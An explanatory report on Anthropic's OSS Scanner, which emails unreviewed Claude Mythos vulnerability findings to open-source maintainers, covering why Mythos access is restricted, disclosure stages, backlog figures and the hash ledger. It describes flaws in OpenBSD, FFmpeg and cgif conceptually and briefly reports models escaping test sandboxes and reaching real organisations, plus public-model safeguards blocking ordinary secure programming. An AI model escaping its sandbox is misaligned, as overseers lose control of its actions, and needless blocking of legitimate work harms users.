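# How OSS Scanner brings Claude Mythos's vulnerability findings to open-source maintainers

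## What OSS Scanner is and whom it serves

OSS Scanner is a free service in which Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models, searches open-source software for security flaws and emails its findings to the software's maintainers. Open-source software (OSS) is software whose source code anyone may read, reuse and change. Anthropic launched the service on 8 October 2026. Projects have to opt in, and Anthropic promises periodic scans with its strongest models to those that do (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). These models include Claude Mythos, a line so capable at hacking that Anthropic opens it only to selected users.

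Projects that enrol in OSS Scanner receive reports that each explain a suspected flaw, give steps to reproduce it and, when Anthropic has one, propose a fix, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*. Anthropic already ran a slower process in which outside security firms check a finding before the project hears of it. OSS Scanner skips that step. Its reports are "fully model-generated, without human review or triage", according to the launch post quoted by Cornelißen (2026), in *OSS Scanner*, so whoever opens the email may be the first person to look at the claim. Some claims will be wrong, as Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*, points out, though in a small early test penetration testers rejected only one of 97, counting genuine duplicates as real.

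Anthropic gives two reasons for the trade. The first is a shortage of reviewers. Its models had produced over 29,000 suspected flaws in six months, and people had checked about 6,000. Anthropic also says that some organisations behind large open-source projects had asked for everything the model found in their software, including unreviewed findings, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*. Cornelißen is less enthusiastic, arguing that Anthropic has solved a problem of its own and that whether it has also solved one for the projects depends on how much time their people have.

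Whether the service suits a project depends largely on whether its maintainers have that time. Anthropic looks for established projects that matter to infrastructure and to users' security, and brand-new projects do not typically qualify. In *OSS Scanner*, the service's overview and FAQ page, Anthropic acknowledges that many projects already have more reports than they can handle. It therefore aims the service at projects that keep up with verified high- and critical-severity reports and want to go further. A widely used library may be important enough to qualify but be a poor fit for a stream of unchecked reports because its only maintainer is a volunteer with little time. Such a project can stay on the reviewed route, and one that enrols and regrets it can pause the reports or go back.

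Cornelißen notes that OSS Scanner is modeled on OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that tests open-source projects with fuzzers, which are programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs and watch for crashes. Anthropic borrows OSS-Fuzz's entry criteria, but the two services produce different output. A fuzzer reports a crash that has already happened, along with the input that caused it. A language model can also read the code and reason that something ought to go wrong, which is a hypothesis until somebody tests it. These hypotheses take more work to check, both for human reviewers and for projects that receive them unreviewed.

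On 15 October, Gooding (2026) described OSS Scanner in the headline *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*. Gooding writes for Socket, a security vendor that lists Anthropic among its customers, so the headline is not a disinterested verdict. It is also close to Anthropic's own language, since the FAQ page offers an "optional fast track". The headline is accurate, with two qualifications. The service gets reports to projects sooner but does not speed up the work of checking and fixing. A given report may also come from a model other than Mythos, since Gooding's summary mentions "Mythos and other Claude models".

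OSS Scanner is one of the first two parts of the Anthropic Cyber Mission, which Anthropic (2026) announced the same day and described as a long-term effort to support defenders. The other part, the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, supplies Claude models, on-site engineers and threat research to companies that protect power grids, water systems and transport networks. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) names eleven founding partners.

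### Vulnerabilities, maintainers and disclosure

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that an attacker can exploit. Anthropic (2026) lists dozens of them on the public dashboard of its disclosure programme, including one in libass, an open-source library that draws subtitles over video. A library is code that other programs include so they don't have to write their own. libass reads subtitle files, which contain the text and instructions on how and where to show it. One of Anthropic's models found that a malformed file could cause libass to read past the end of a buffer, or block of memory. Programmers call this mistake an out-of-bounds read.

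An out-of-bounds read often only crashes the program, but in worse cases it exposes whatever data lies next in memory. An out-of-bounds write is more dangerous and can let an attacker take over the program. The dashboard rates the libass flaw as high.

A bug like this is a vulnerability when an attacker can control the input. People download subtitle files from strangers, so an attacker can write a malicious one and wait for somebody to open it. If the file could come only from the program's own author, the same bug would just be a nuisance. Projects differ on which inputs and users they consider potentially hostile, and a project's statement of these is its threat model. An AI model that scans the code without knowing the threat model can report a real bug that the project does not regard as a security problem.

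Many of the flaws on Anthropic's list are memory errors, but others can be exploited without corrupting memory. In Rocket.Chat, a workplace messaging program, a critical flaw let an attacker bypass the login and gain administrator rights. In wolfSSL, an encryption library, another let an attacker forge the digital certificates that computers use to identify the servers they connect to. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6, a model that preceded Mythos, found a simple flaw that could crash GhostScript, a common tool for processing PDF files.

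The libass example also shows why Anthropic directs its effort at shared code. Video players such as VLC and mpv use libass, so a flaw in the library affects every program that passes it untrusted subtitles, even if the program's own code has no mistakes. The same is true of libraries that read XML files, unpack archives or encrypt connections, which are built into products whose users have never heard of them. Anthropic's Cyber Mission announcement describes open source as "free, shared code that most software depends on". A single repair to a library can protect every product that uses it, but only once each product adopts the repaired version, and some do so late or never.

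That repair is up to the maintainers, who are responsible for an open-source project and decide what goes into its code and when a new version comes out. Outsiders, including Anthropic, can propose a patch, meaning a change that removes the flaw, but they cannot release it. Fortune's *Anthropic rolls out AI tool that can hunt software bugs* (2026) describes maintainers as often under-resourced. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says that volunteers or nonprofit foundations often run projects on which some of the world's most widely used programs depend. A few projects have paid engineers, but many are maintained in someone's spare time.

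A candidate is a suspected flaw that a model has produced and nobody has yet checked. Before a maintainer repairs it, someone has to triage it, which means reproducing it, deciding whether it is real and rating its severity. Reproducing a flaw is fastest with a reproducer, an input or program that triggers it. For libass, that would be the malformed subtitle file. If the file makes the library misbehave, the maintainer has evidence to work from. If nothing happens, the maintainer has to find out whether the claim is false or the instructions are incomplete, which can take much longer.

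Severity is less clear-cut. It is usually rated low, medium, high or critical, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) distinguishes three possible assessors: Claude when it first analyses the finding, the outside security firm during triage, and the maintainer, typically in a published advisory. The firm rates only the findings it reviews, so a maintainer who gets an unreviewed report starts with only Claude's rating of its own finding. This matters when twenty reports arrive together and the maintainer has to choose where to begin.

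All of this happens in private at first. If Anthropic published the details of the libass flaw on the day a model found it, attackers could write harmful subtitle files while video players were still exposed. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), the finder tells the maintainers confidentially and gives them time to issue a fix before the details become public. The practice long predates AI, and Anthropic follows it for findings that its outside reviewers have confirmed.

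The CVE programme (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) issues identifiers for publicly disclosed flaws. The libass flaw, for example, is CVE-2026-61627. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, has its own advisory database, whose identifiers begin with GHSA. A company can use either identifier to check whether it runs an affected version. Counting these identifiers is not a reliable way to count fixed bugs, because they don't always match bugs one to one. One flaw in libexpat, an XML library, has both a CVE and a GHSA number, and one finding in the FreeBSD operating system combines two flaws and has two CVE numbers. Some maintainers also ship a fix without publishing an advisory, a choice Anthropic leaves to them.

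### The path from model to release

To see how a finding moves through OSS Scanner, suppose the libass flaw had gone through it.

Anthropic runs Mythos or another Claude model on the project's code, and the maintainers receive only the model's output. The first scan after enrolment covers the existing code. Later scans look for flaws that new changes have introduced and for any that earlier scans missed. In the code that lays out subtitles, the model finds a read that can run past its buffer.

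Anthropic then emails the report to the maintainers. The report explains the flaw, gives steps to reproduce it and may include a proposed patch. After the first scan, it arrives as part of a bundle. On the reviewed route, a security firm would have checked the model's findings before they reached the maintainers.

The maintainers now have to check the report. They run the reproducer to see whether libass reads memory it should not, compare the result with their threat model, look for an earlier report of the same bug, and assign their own severity. If the report fails at any of these steps, they have wasted their time.

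If the finding holds up, someone writes a fix or adapts the proposed one. A model's patch needs the same scrutiny as a stranger's because it may fix the symptom on the reported line but not the cause, or break subtitles that used to display correctly.

The maintainers then release a new version, with an advisory and a CVE number if they choose to publish one. On Anthropic's dashboard, the finding would now count as patched upstream, meaning in the original project rather than in the products that use its code. A viewer is safe only after the video player's makers have built in the new libass and the viewer has installed the update.

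## Why access to Claude Mythos is restricted, and how its findings are shared

OSS Scanner gives maintainers findings from Mythos but not access to the model. Access is restricted because the model Anthropic had in April 2026 could both find serious security flaws and write working attacks on them.

### What Mythos Preview could do

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes several weeks of tests on the first version of the model. The researchers placed an open-source project in a container, a closed-off environment without internet access, and asked Mythos Preview to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where something might go wrong and ran the program to check. Many copies worked at once, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain interesting bugs. A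 final copy judged whether each reported bug was real and worth pursuing.

One bug had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It was in the code for TCP, a protocol that computers use to exchange data reliably. A receiver can acknowledge separate ranges of the data it has received, so that the sender resends only what is missing. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps between those ranges. The code checked that the end of each acknowledged range was plausible but did not check the start. If an acknowledgement removed the only gap on the list and also triggered the addition of a new one, the code wrote to a list entry that no longer existed, which crashed the machine.

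That combination requires the start of the range to be below the gap and also above the highest byte acknowledged so far, which could pass OpenBSD's checks only because the 32-bit numbers wrap around and OpenBSD compared them by subtraction. If an attacker chose a start about 2^31 away from the real values, both subtractions overflowed and both conditions came out true. Anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine could crash it this way. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this bug cost under $50, though nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

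The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on. FFmpeg divides each frame into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each part of the picture, marking unclaimed parts with the number 65,535. Ordinary video has a handful of slices per frame, but an attacker can build a frame with 65,536, so that one slice has the marker's number. The decoder then mistakes an empty position for a neighbouring part of the same slice and writes outside its memory. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. Such tools are unlikely to produce a frame like this by chance, but a model that reads the code can work out that it would cause trouble.

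These two bugs alone would hardly justify restricting access to a model, since the first only crashes machines and Carlini and colleagues thought the second would be hard to exploit. They were more worried by how often Mythos Preview could write an exploit, meaning an input or program that uses a flaw to do what an attacker wants. Claude Opus 4.6, the earlier model, had turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Mozilla had already patched those flaws, so the test put no up-to-date browser at risk. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked the model one evening to find a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a complete exploit the next morning.

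Scores on CyberGym, an academic benchmark from 2025, show how quickly this ability developed. CyberGym uses about 1,500 past flaws in real open-source projects. In its main task, a model gets the code from before the fix and a description of the flaw, and has to write a reproducer, which is an input that triggers the flaw. Anthropic reports that language models solved under 20% at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Anthropic calls this finding vulnerabilities, but the description leaves the model less to find, so the score is better evidence that models can write reproducers. A model may also remember an old flaw from its training data, which is one reason Carlini and colleagues turned to unreported bugs.

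### Why Anthropic withheld the model

A request to find a flaw in FFmpeg looks the same whether it comes from a maintainer or a criminal. Anthropic also could not simply leave out Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws, because it had not trained the model specifically for hacking. Carlini and colleagues attribute the model's skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, and say the same improvements help with both patching and exploiting.

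Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, citing fuzzers as a precedent. When fuzzers became widely used, people feared that attackers would use them to find more bugs. Attackers did, but fuzzing also became a standard way to protect open-source software. They are less confident about the transition, when attackers could have the advantage if AI companies release such models carelessly. Attackers can exploit a flaw until defenders have found it, fixed it and got the fix onto people's machines.

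Anthropic therefore gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first. Jeff Williams, the founder of the software security organisation OWASP, called it "highly questionable" that Anthropic could limit malicious use (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic Launches Project Glasswing to Use AI to Find and Fix Critical*). On 2 June, Anthropic acknowledged that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It was difficult to make safeguards that were strong but also precise enough to allow legitimate security work.

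A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic explained at the launch that it is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but with stricter safeguards. To get around the problem of precision, the company had Fable 5 block security work that could help either attackers or defenders. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the safeguards on its public models as "conservative" and confirms that they block most cyber work. They also interfere with some ordinary secure programming. Maintainers could now use much of the model's capability, but not for the vulnerability scanning that OSS Scanner would later provide.

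### Who has had access

Access began on 7 April 2026 with Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing critical software. Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the programme's roughly 50 existing partners.

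Some open-source projects benefited from this directly. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many projects, joined Glasswing and ran its own scans. It based each scan on the project's threat model. According to the foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale*, scans with a reviewed threat model cost roughly a fifth less than scans without one. The model wasted less effort rediscovering documented design decisions. An organisation with direct access can make such adjustments itself if it has people who know how.

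Access widened unevenly. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* reports that a US directive forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5 worldwide. Mythos 5 also became unavailable for a time. Anthropic later restored it for a set of US organisations with the government's approval, according to the list of announcements on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. Defenders who depend on a hosted model can lose access for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

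On 21 August Anthropic let more organisations use Mythos indirectly. It put Mythos 5 into Claude Security, a scanning product for business customers, and began working with security companies to build the model into their products. In September it released Mythos 5.1, again only to vetted users (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026).

Individual maintainers gained a new way to access Mythos on 6 October, two days before OSS Scanner launched. Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals apply to use its models with fewer safeguards, and included Mythos 5.1. Todd describes this as a merger of the programme with Glasswing (*Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and on 30 November Anthropic made it available to verified US public-sector teams through Amazon's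 cloud for government work (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

As of early December, the programme has three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) help page sets out:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities. Individuals can apply, and the page expressly mentions open-source maintainers.
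- **Red Team Access** adds exploit development and authorised break-in tests. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users.
- **Specialized Access** is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government and allows up to 25 users. Glasswing members move to this tier.

A maintainer can apply to use Mythos directly. Applicants need a paid Claude plan, a government-issued photo ID and possibly a live selfie, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications for the Defense Access tier within two days. Anthropic normally retains users' data to monitor for misuse. From 15 December, it also requires phishing-resistant login methods and no longer accepts long-lived access keys for this tier. Mythos is still restricted, but less tightly than in April, when Anthropic gave access to roughly 50 organisations and told interested maintainers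 to apply through a separate programme, Claude for Open Source.

### Findings without the model

When it opened Claude Security to Mythos, Anthropic explained why it would share the model's results more widely than the model itself. Anthropic considers direct access the riskiest, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards an attack. If users can only receive a particular output, such as a patch or a security alert, the risk is "much lower". A customer of a patching tool, for example, cannot ask the underlying model for an exploit. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) calls this distinction between direct access and limited output "the whole design".

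OSS Scanner, which Anthropic launched seven weeks later, works on the same principle. Anthropic chooses Mythos's instructions and maintainers receive reports on their own projects, so they cannot run Mythos on somebody else's software or ask it to turn a bug into an attack.

| | Direct access to Mythos | Claude Security | OSS Scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the scan | The approved user | Anthropic's hosted service, on repositories the customer selects | Anthropic |
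| Who pays | The user; for a million tokens, Mythos 5.2 costs at least $8 (input) or $40 (output) | The customer, at the cost of the tokens | Anthropic |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals that pass verification; individuals only for Defense Access | Claude Enterprise customers, for code they own | Core maintainers of established open-source projects that matter to security |
| What comes out | Whatever the model produces within the limits of the user's tier | Findings with a severity rating, evidence and guidance on a fix | Emailed reports with steps to reproduce and sometimes a patch |

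Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. After the free credits ran out, Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, so the price has fallen by about two thirds in eight months. A large scan can still be expensive for a volunteer, and users with direct access also have to set up the scan and sort through the results. Even a fast review can take days of a professional's time. According to Anthropic, one analyst at Booz Allen, a consultancy that took part in Glasswing, reviewed eight systems spread over 138 repositories in twelve days.

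Claude Security does more of this work for the user. It reads the code, drafts a threat model that the customer can correct, and has Claude check its own findings before users see them. Users see how an attack would work and how to fix the flaw, "without direct model access" (*Use Claude Security*, Anthropic's guide). When the security vendor Semgrep ran its own benchmark, it could use Mythos only through Claude Security, and the model still found many critical and high-risk flaws (*We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*). The model evidently keeps much of its value for defence when users see only its findings.

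However, Claude Security can't replace OSS Scanner, because customers may scan only code that they own and have the right to scan, and the terms exclude open-source projects outside the company's own codebase. Without that rule, a customer could collect unpublished flaws in other people's software. But anyone can copy open-source code into a private repository, so this contract term depends partly on customers' honesty and on Anthropic's monitoring. OSS Scanner avoids this weakness by sending findings to the people who maintain the code.

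### What the separation does not protect against

Keeping the model away from users limits the damage a single leak can do. An attacker with unrestricted use of Mythos could search any program for flaws, while one who breaks into a maintainer's email account may find flaws in one project. For that project, though, a leaked report could be nearly as useful to the attacker as the model itself, because it explains an unfixed flaw and how to trigger it, which spares the attacker the most laborious part of the search.

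A reproducer is usually not a working attack. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* compares finding a vulnerability to noticing a weakness in a padlock's design, and building an exploit to making a lockpick that uses the weakness. Turning a malformed subtitle file that crashes a video player into one that takes over the computer requires further work. AI models are speeding up that work. Mythos wrote an exploit for an already public flaw in the core of Windows in 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). OSS Scanner's reports can describe flaws that have no patch yet, so even users who install every update would be exposed.

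Restricting access to the model also doesn't limit what it might do while Anthropic runs it. In July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had reached real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations. The incident supports sealing off the environment in which the model works, whoever is in charge of it, more than it supports TNW's case for sharing results instead of access. Kovacs (2026) notes in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic reported fewer escapes from such environments in controlled tests of Mythos 5.2.

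It is also unclear how much of OSS Scanner's output comes from Mythos, because Anthropic promises scans with its strongest models but does not commit to a particular version. Claude Security uses other models for simple steps such as listing a project's files, and doing the same in OSS Scanner would do no harm. The choice of model matters more for finding bugs. On Anthropic's test of rediscovering known CVEs, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% and Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3% (Anthropic). Published results for the newest version therefore may not apply to every report maintainers receive.

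### How long the defenders' lead may last

Anthropic expected the restriction to work only for a short time. It described Glasswing as a way to give defenders time before models with similar abilities became generally available or reached malicious actors. In April, it predicted that this would happen soon.

Some critics thought Mythos's lead over other models was small from the start. Schneier's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out that the security company Aisle replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. This matters because anyone can download an open model and run it without a company blocking their requests. But Aisle was working from published examples, and recognising a known flaw is easier than finding it in a large codebase, and easier still than writing the exploit. Aisle's work suggests that the lead in spotting bugs was smaller than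 the headlines implied. It is weaker evidence about searching whole projects or attacking them, where Mythos Preview had improved most clearly on Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's generally available models can quickly match its restricted ones. Mythos 5.1 appeared in September 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5 was generally available within about five weeks, by 6 October. With its safeguards switched off, Opus 5.5 did better than Mythos 5.1 on both cybersecurity tests for which Anthropic gives scores, reaching 67.6% against 61.7% on CyScenarioBench and 81.3% against 78.3% on rediscovering CVEs. Only the safeguards kept the public from using these capabilities. The same is true of Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2.

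For Anthropic's models, the lead now depends largely on whether those safeguards hold. Infosecurity Magazine notes that criminals have got around other AI models' safeguards. The lead also depends on competitors such as OpenAI, which has its own restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, and a similar programme for vetted security teams. GPT-6 Cyber scored 61% on CyScenarioBench, but each company's scores come from different tasks, so this figure doesn't show how far apart the companies are.

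The case for OSS Scanner is stronger if Claude Mythos has only a short lead over other models. If one model can find a flaw, another may find it a few months later, perhaps on behalf of an attacker. A correct finding protects nobody while it waits in Anthropic's queue. Sending findings straight to maintainers gives them more time to repair the software before an attacker finds the flaws, but it also sends them the mistaken ones. The maintainers still have to make the repairs. Of the 5,087 vulnerabilities that Anthropic had disclosed to open-source projects by 2 November, it knew of patches for 629.

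## The human-reviewed route for Mythos findings and its backlog

Anthropic originally had people check every finding before it told the maintainers. It began in February 2026 with more than 500 high-severity flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in open-source software, a batch small enough for Anthropic's own staff to start on.

### The first 500 flaws

In a post published with that model, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues describe putting Claude in a virtual machine, or simulated computer, with the latest versions of open-source projects and ordinary tools such as debuggers and fuzzers, but no special instructions on how to use them. They focused on memory errors because these are comparatively easy to confirm. Either the program crashes, or a tool called an address sanitizer detects it reading or writing where it should not. Logic errors, such as a login check that admits the wrong person,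 are harder to confirm because the program keeps running normally.

Many crashes are harmless, so Claude then critiqued and ranked its results and removed duplicates. Anthropic's security researchers validated each of the first findings and wrote the patches by hand. As the number of findings grew, Anthropic brought in outside researchers.

One of the flaws was in cgif, a library for GIF images. The library assumed that compressed data is never larger than the original. GIF compression builds a dictionary of recurring sequences and replaces each with a short code. When the dictionary fills up, the compressor inserts an extra "clear" code, and the output can then outgrow the input and overflow the buffer. Claude worked this out from its understanding of the algorithm and wrote a reproducer. As with the FFmpeg flaw, a fuzzer could run every line of the code and still miss the flaw.

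Carlini and colleagues said this flaw and two others, in GhostScript and OpenSC, had been patched. Two weeks later Joe (2026), a contributor to the oss-security mailing list, traced the fixes. cgif had released a version with the fix, but GhostScript had fixed its code without yet releasing it, so its users were still exposed. None of the three flaws appeared to have a CVE number.

### From candidate to identifier

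Mythos Preview found far more suspected flaws than a few researchers could check. By 22 May, Anthropic had used it to scan over 1,000 projects, and it had flagged more than 23,000 suspected flaws. Anthropic brought in six outside security firms to review them and began publishing its progress on a dashboard.

A finding enters the dashboard as a candidate. In May, the candidate total covered only findings from Mythos Preview. It now also includes findings from later Mythos models and other Claude models, and the dashboard does not separate them.

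One of the six firms then triages the candidate, though in May Anthropic still did some of this work itself. Candidates that look critical or high in severity get priority. If the flaw is real, the reviewers check whether a fix already exists and write a detailed report for the maintainers. Under Anthropic's policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, reports must carry a label saying that AI found the flaw, and they include a candidate patch when Anthropic's tools have produced one. Anthropic also commits to trying to agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large volume of findings.

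The firms correct some of Claude's severity ratings. On 2 November Anthropic compared the two sets of ratings for 1,868 findings and found that 88% matched exactly. Agreement was much lower for the 302 findings that Claude had rated critical. The firms agreed on 170 of them (56%) and downgraded most of the others to high. Anthropic attributes the differences to each project's own severity rules, which the firms take into account but Claude does not have when it runs.

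Maintainers marked the ratings down further. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among findings both Claude and a maintainer had rated by late August, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. One of the downgraded flaws was in Temporal, a system for running long automated workflows. Mythos rated the flaw critical because an attacker could interfere with other users' workflows. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, the maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because the attacker would already need to control an area of the system that held a privileged internal credential. That condition depends on how people deploy the software and is hard to judge from the source code.

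The dashboard counts a finding as reported once its report has been sent. Anthropic also calls this stage "disclosed", although only the maintainers have been told. A finding becomes "acknowledged" when a maintainer responds in any way, even if they don't agree that the flaw is real. Maintainers had acknowledged 91% of reported findings in May and 71% by 2 November.

A finding counts as patched upstream once the maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to the report. Anthropic uses Claude to look for fixes released without an advisory and probably misses a few. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) disputes Anthropic's reported progress on fixes, citing a much lower number from Anthropic's own public ledger.

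The last figure on the dashboard is the number of identifiers assigned to Anthropic's findings, which had reached 733 by 2 November (230 CVE numbers and 503 GitHub advisories). That is more than the number of patched flaws, partly because Anthropic counts an identifier even if no patch has shipped.

### How the backlog grew

The dashboard's totals on three dates show how unevenly these stages have moved. The shares and the unreviewed remainder follow from the totals.

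| | 22 May 2026 | 2 October 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 29,439 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,123 | 6,376 |
| Reviewed share of candidates | 8.3% | 20.8% | 16.8% |
| Candidates without outside review | 21,119 | 23,316 | 31,590 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 1,596 | 6,157 | 5,087 |
| Patched upstream | 97 | 516 | 629 |

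The running total of reported findings fell by 1,070 in October. Anthropic explains that many of them duplicated others, so it stopped counting the duplicates, along with some findings it had withdrawn. In late August, Garrity had found only two entries marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger. By early November, VulnCheck counted roughly 1,654. The correction also raised the patched share of reported findings, which went from 8.4% to 12.4% but would have reached only 10.2% with October's larger total as the denominator.

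The backlog grew unevenly, and it stayed at about 21,100 unreviewed candidates between 22 May and 26 August. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives a review total of 5,008 for 26 August, and Garrity recorded 26,153 candidates in the same update. Over those three months, the firms had therefore reviewed 3,108 findings while the models added 3,134.

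The models then began adding candidates much faster than the firms reviewed them. They added about 33 a day over the summer, about 89 a day between 26 August and 2 October, and 275 a day in October, for a total of 8,527 that month. The firms reviewed about 30 findings a day throughout the summer and September, but the total reviewed rose by only 253 in October, about eight a day.

At the summer's pace, the firms would need nearly three years to review the 31,590 remaining candidates, even if the models found nothing more. At October's pace, they would need over ten years. In June, when the backlog was smaller, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* estimated 2.4 years. That estimate was based on how fast Anthropic was sending reports, most of which no firm had reviewed, so it is a poor measure of how fast people can check findings.

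October's net increase of 253 reviews is also a poor guide to how many findings the firms can review. Anthropic was removing findings from its totals that month, and if some of those had been reviewed, the firms checked more than 253. Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports by the time it launched OSS Scanner, which leaves about 1,200 reviewed reports in October's total of 6,157. By 2 November, it had sent 1,862 reviewed reports. If those figures are comparable, the number of reviewed reports sent rose by more than 600 in a month when the number of reviews rose by 253. The firms also do work other than reviewing, and they may have been writing up old findings instead of opening new ones.

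Anthropic could also have slowed down on purpose. As early as May, it noted that some maintainers had asked it to send fewer reports because they needed more time to design patches. The dashboard shows that reviewing did not expand when the number of candidates jumped, but it gives no staffing figures or hours worked, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

More reviewers would not necessarily get findings to maintainers sooner, because a second queue has formed after review. By 2 November the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, 4,147 more than had been reported through the reviewed route, up from a difference of 1,259 in May. Some confirmed findings need no report because someone else has already reported them, and Anthropic may have sent others directly. But Anthropic acknowledges that many are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. In May, 827 of those waiting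 were high or critical by the best rating available.

Delay can waste the effort of checking and reporting a flaw even when no attacker finds it, because someone else may fix it first. Garrity identified 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In one case, the security company Aisle had found a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report arrived.

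### What the 94.2% true positive rate counts

By 2 November, the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 6,009 of them (94.2%) to be real. Anthropic calls this percentage its true positive rate, but a finding can count as a true positive without being useful to a maintainer.

The rate includes duplicates, which are real bugs that had already been reported, and "won't fix" cases. In these, the bug is real but the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, perhaps because it lies outside the project's threat model or in code that users can't normally reach. For example, a libass crash that only the library's own developers could trigger would still count as a true positive.

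Anthropic does this because the firms give their verdict before the maintainers see the report, and only the maintainers can decide whether to fix something. Anthropic concedes that a firm may also get a verdict wrong, and considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one. It does not publish how many of the 6,009 are duplicates or "won't fix" cases, so outsiders cannot calculate the stricter rate.

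The reviewed findings are not representative of the rest either. Help Net Security reports this caution from Echo, a software supply chain company, and Anthropic's May figures support it. Mythos Preview had rated 27% of all candidates as high or critical, but these made up about 92% of the findings people had reviewed, because reviewers started with the most serious. Of the 1,752 high- or critical-rated findings they assessed, 90.6% were real and 62.4% kept a rating of high or critical. The candidates still waiting could be more or less accurate, so applying the 94.2% figure to them is a guess.

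The share of reviewed findings that were confirmed rose from 90.8% in May to 91.4% in August and 94.2% in November. The totals do not support attributing this rise to better models. Between 26 August and 2 November, reviewed findings increased by 1,368 and confirmed findings by 1,433, so new reviews alone can't explain the increase in confirmations. Rejected findings fell from 432 to 367, so at least 65 earlier rejections must have become confirmations or dropped out of the count.

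There may be a good reason for the change, such as a firm reproducing a bug on a second attempt or Anthropic removing rejected findings that duplicated others. Anthropic doesn't mention either in its list of changes to the dashboard. VulnCheck also questions how the rate treats duplicates and withdrawn findings. Until Anthropic explains the change, the rise is weak evidence that its newer models make fewer mistakes.

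### The public ledger

Anthropic can't publish a flaw before it is fixed, but it wants to be able to prove later that it knew of the flaw and hasn't rewritten the details, so it keeps a public ledger of hashes. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. The same document always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody has a practical way to reconstruct the document from the string or to write a different document that gives the same string.

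Anthropic uses a hash function called SHA-3-512, whose output is 512 bits long. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, it writes a document in a fixed format and publishes only the hash. In the libass case, the document would include:

- the project, the type of bug, the exact version of the code and the place in it;
- the time of discovery and the severity ratings known at that point;
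- the description, the technical details and the steps to reproduce the flaw;
- a second hash, which ties the document to the reproducer file.

An outsider who guessed that Anthropic had found an out-of-bounds read in libass couldn't use the ledger to confirm it, because the hash covers the whole text and they would have to match every word.

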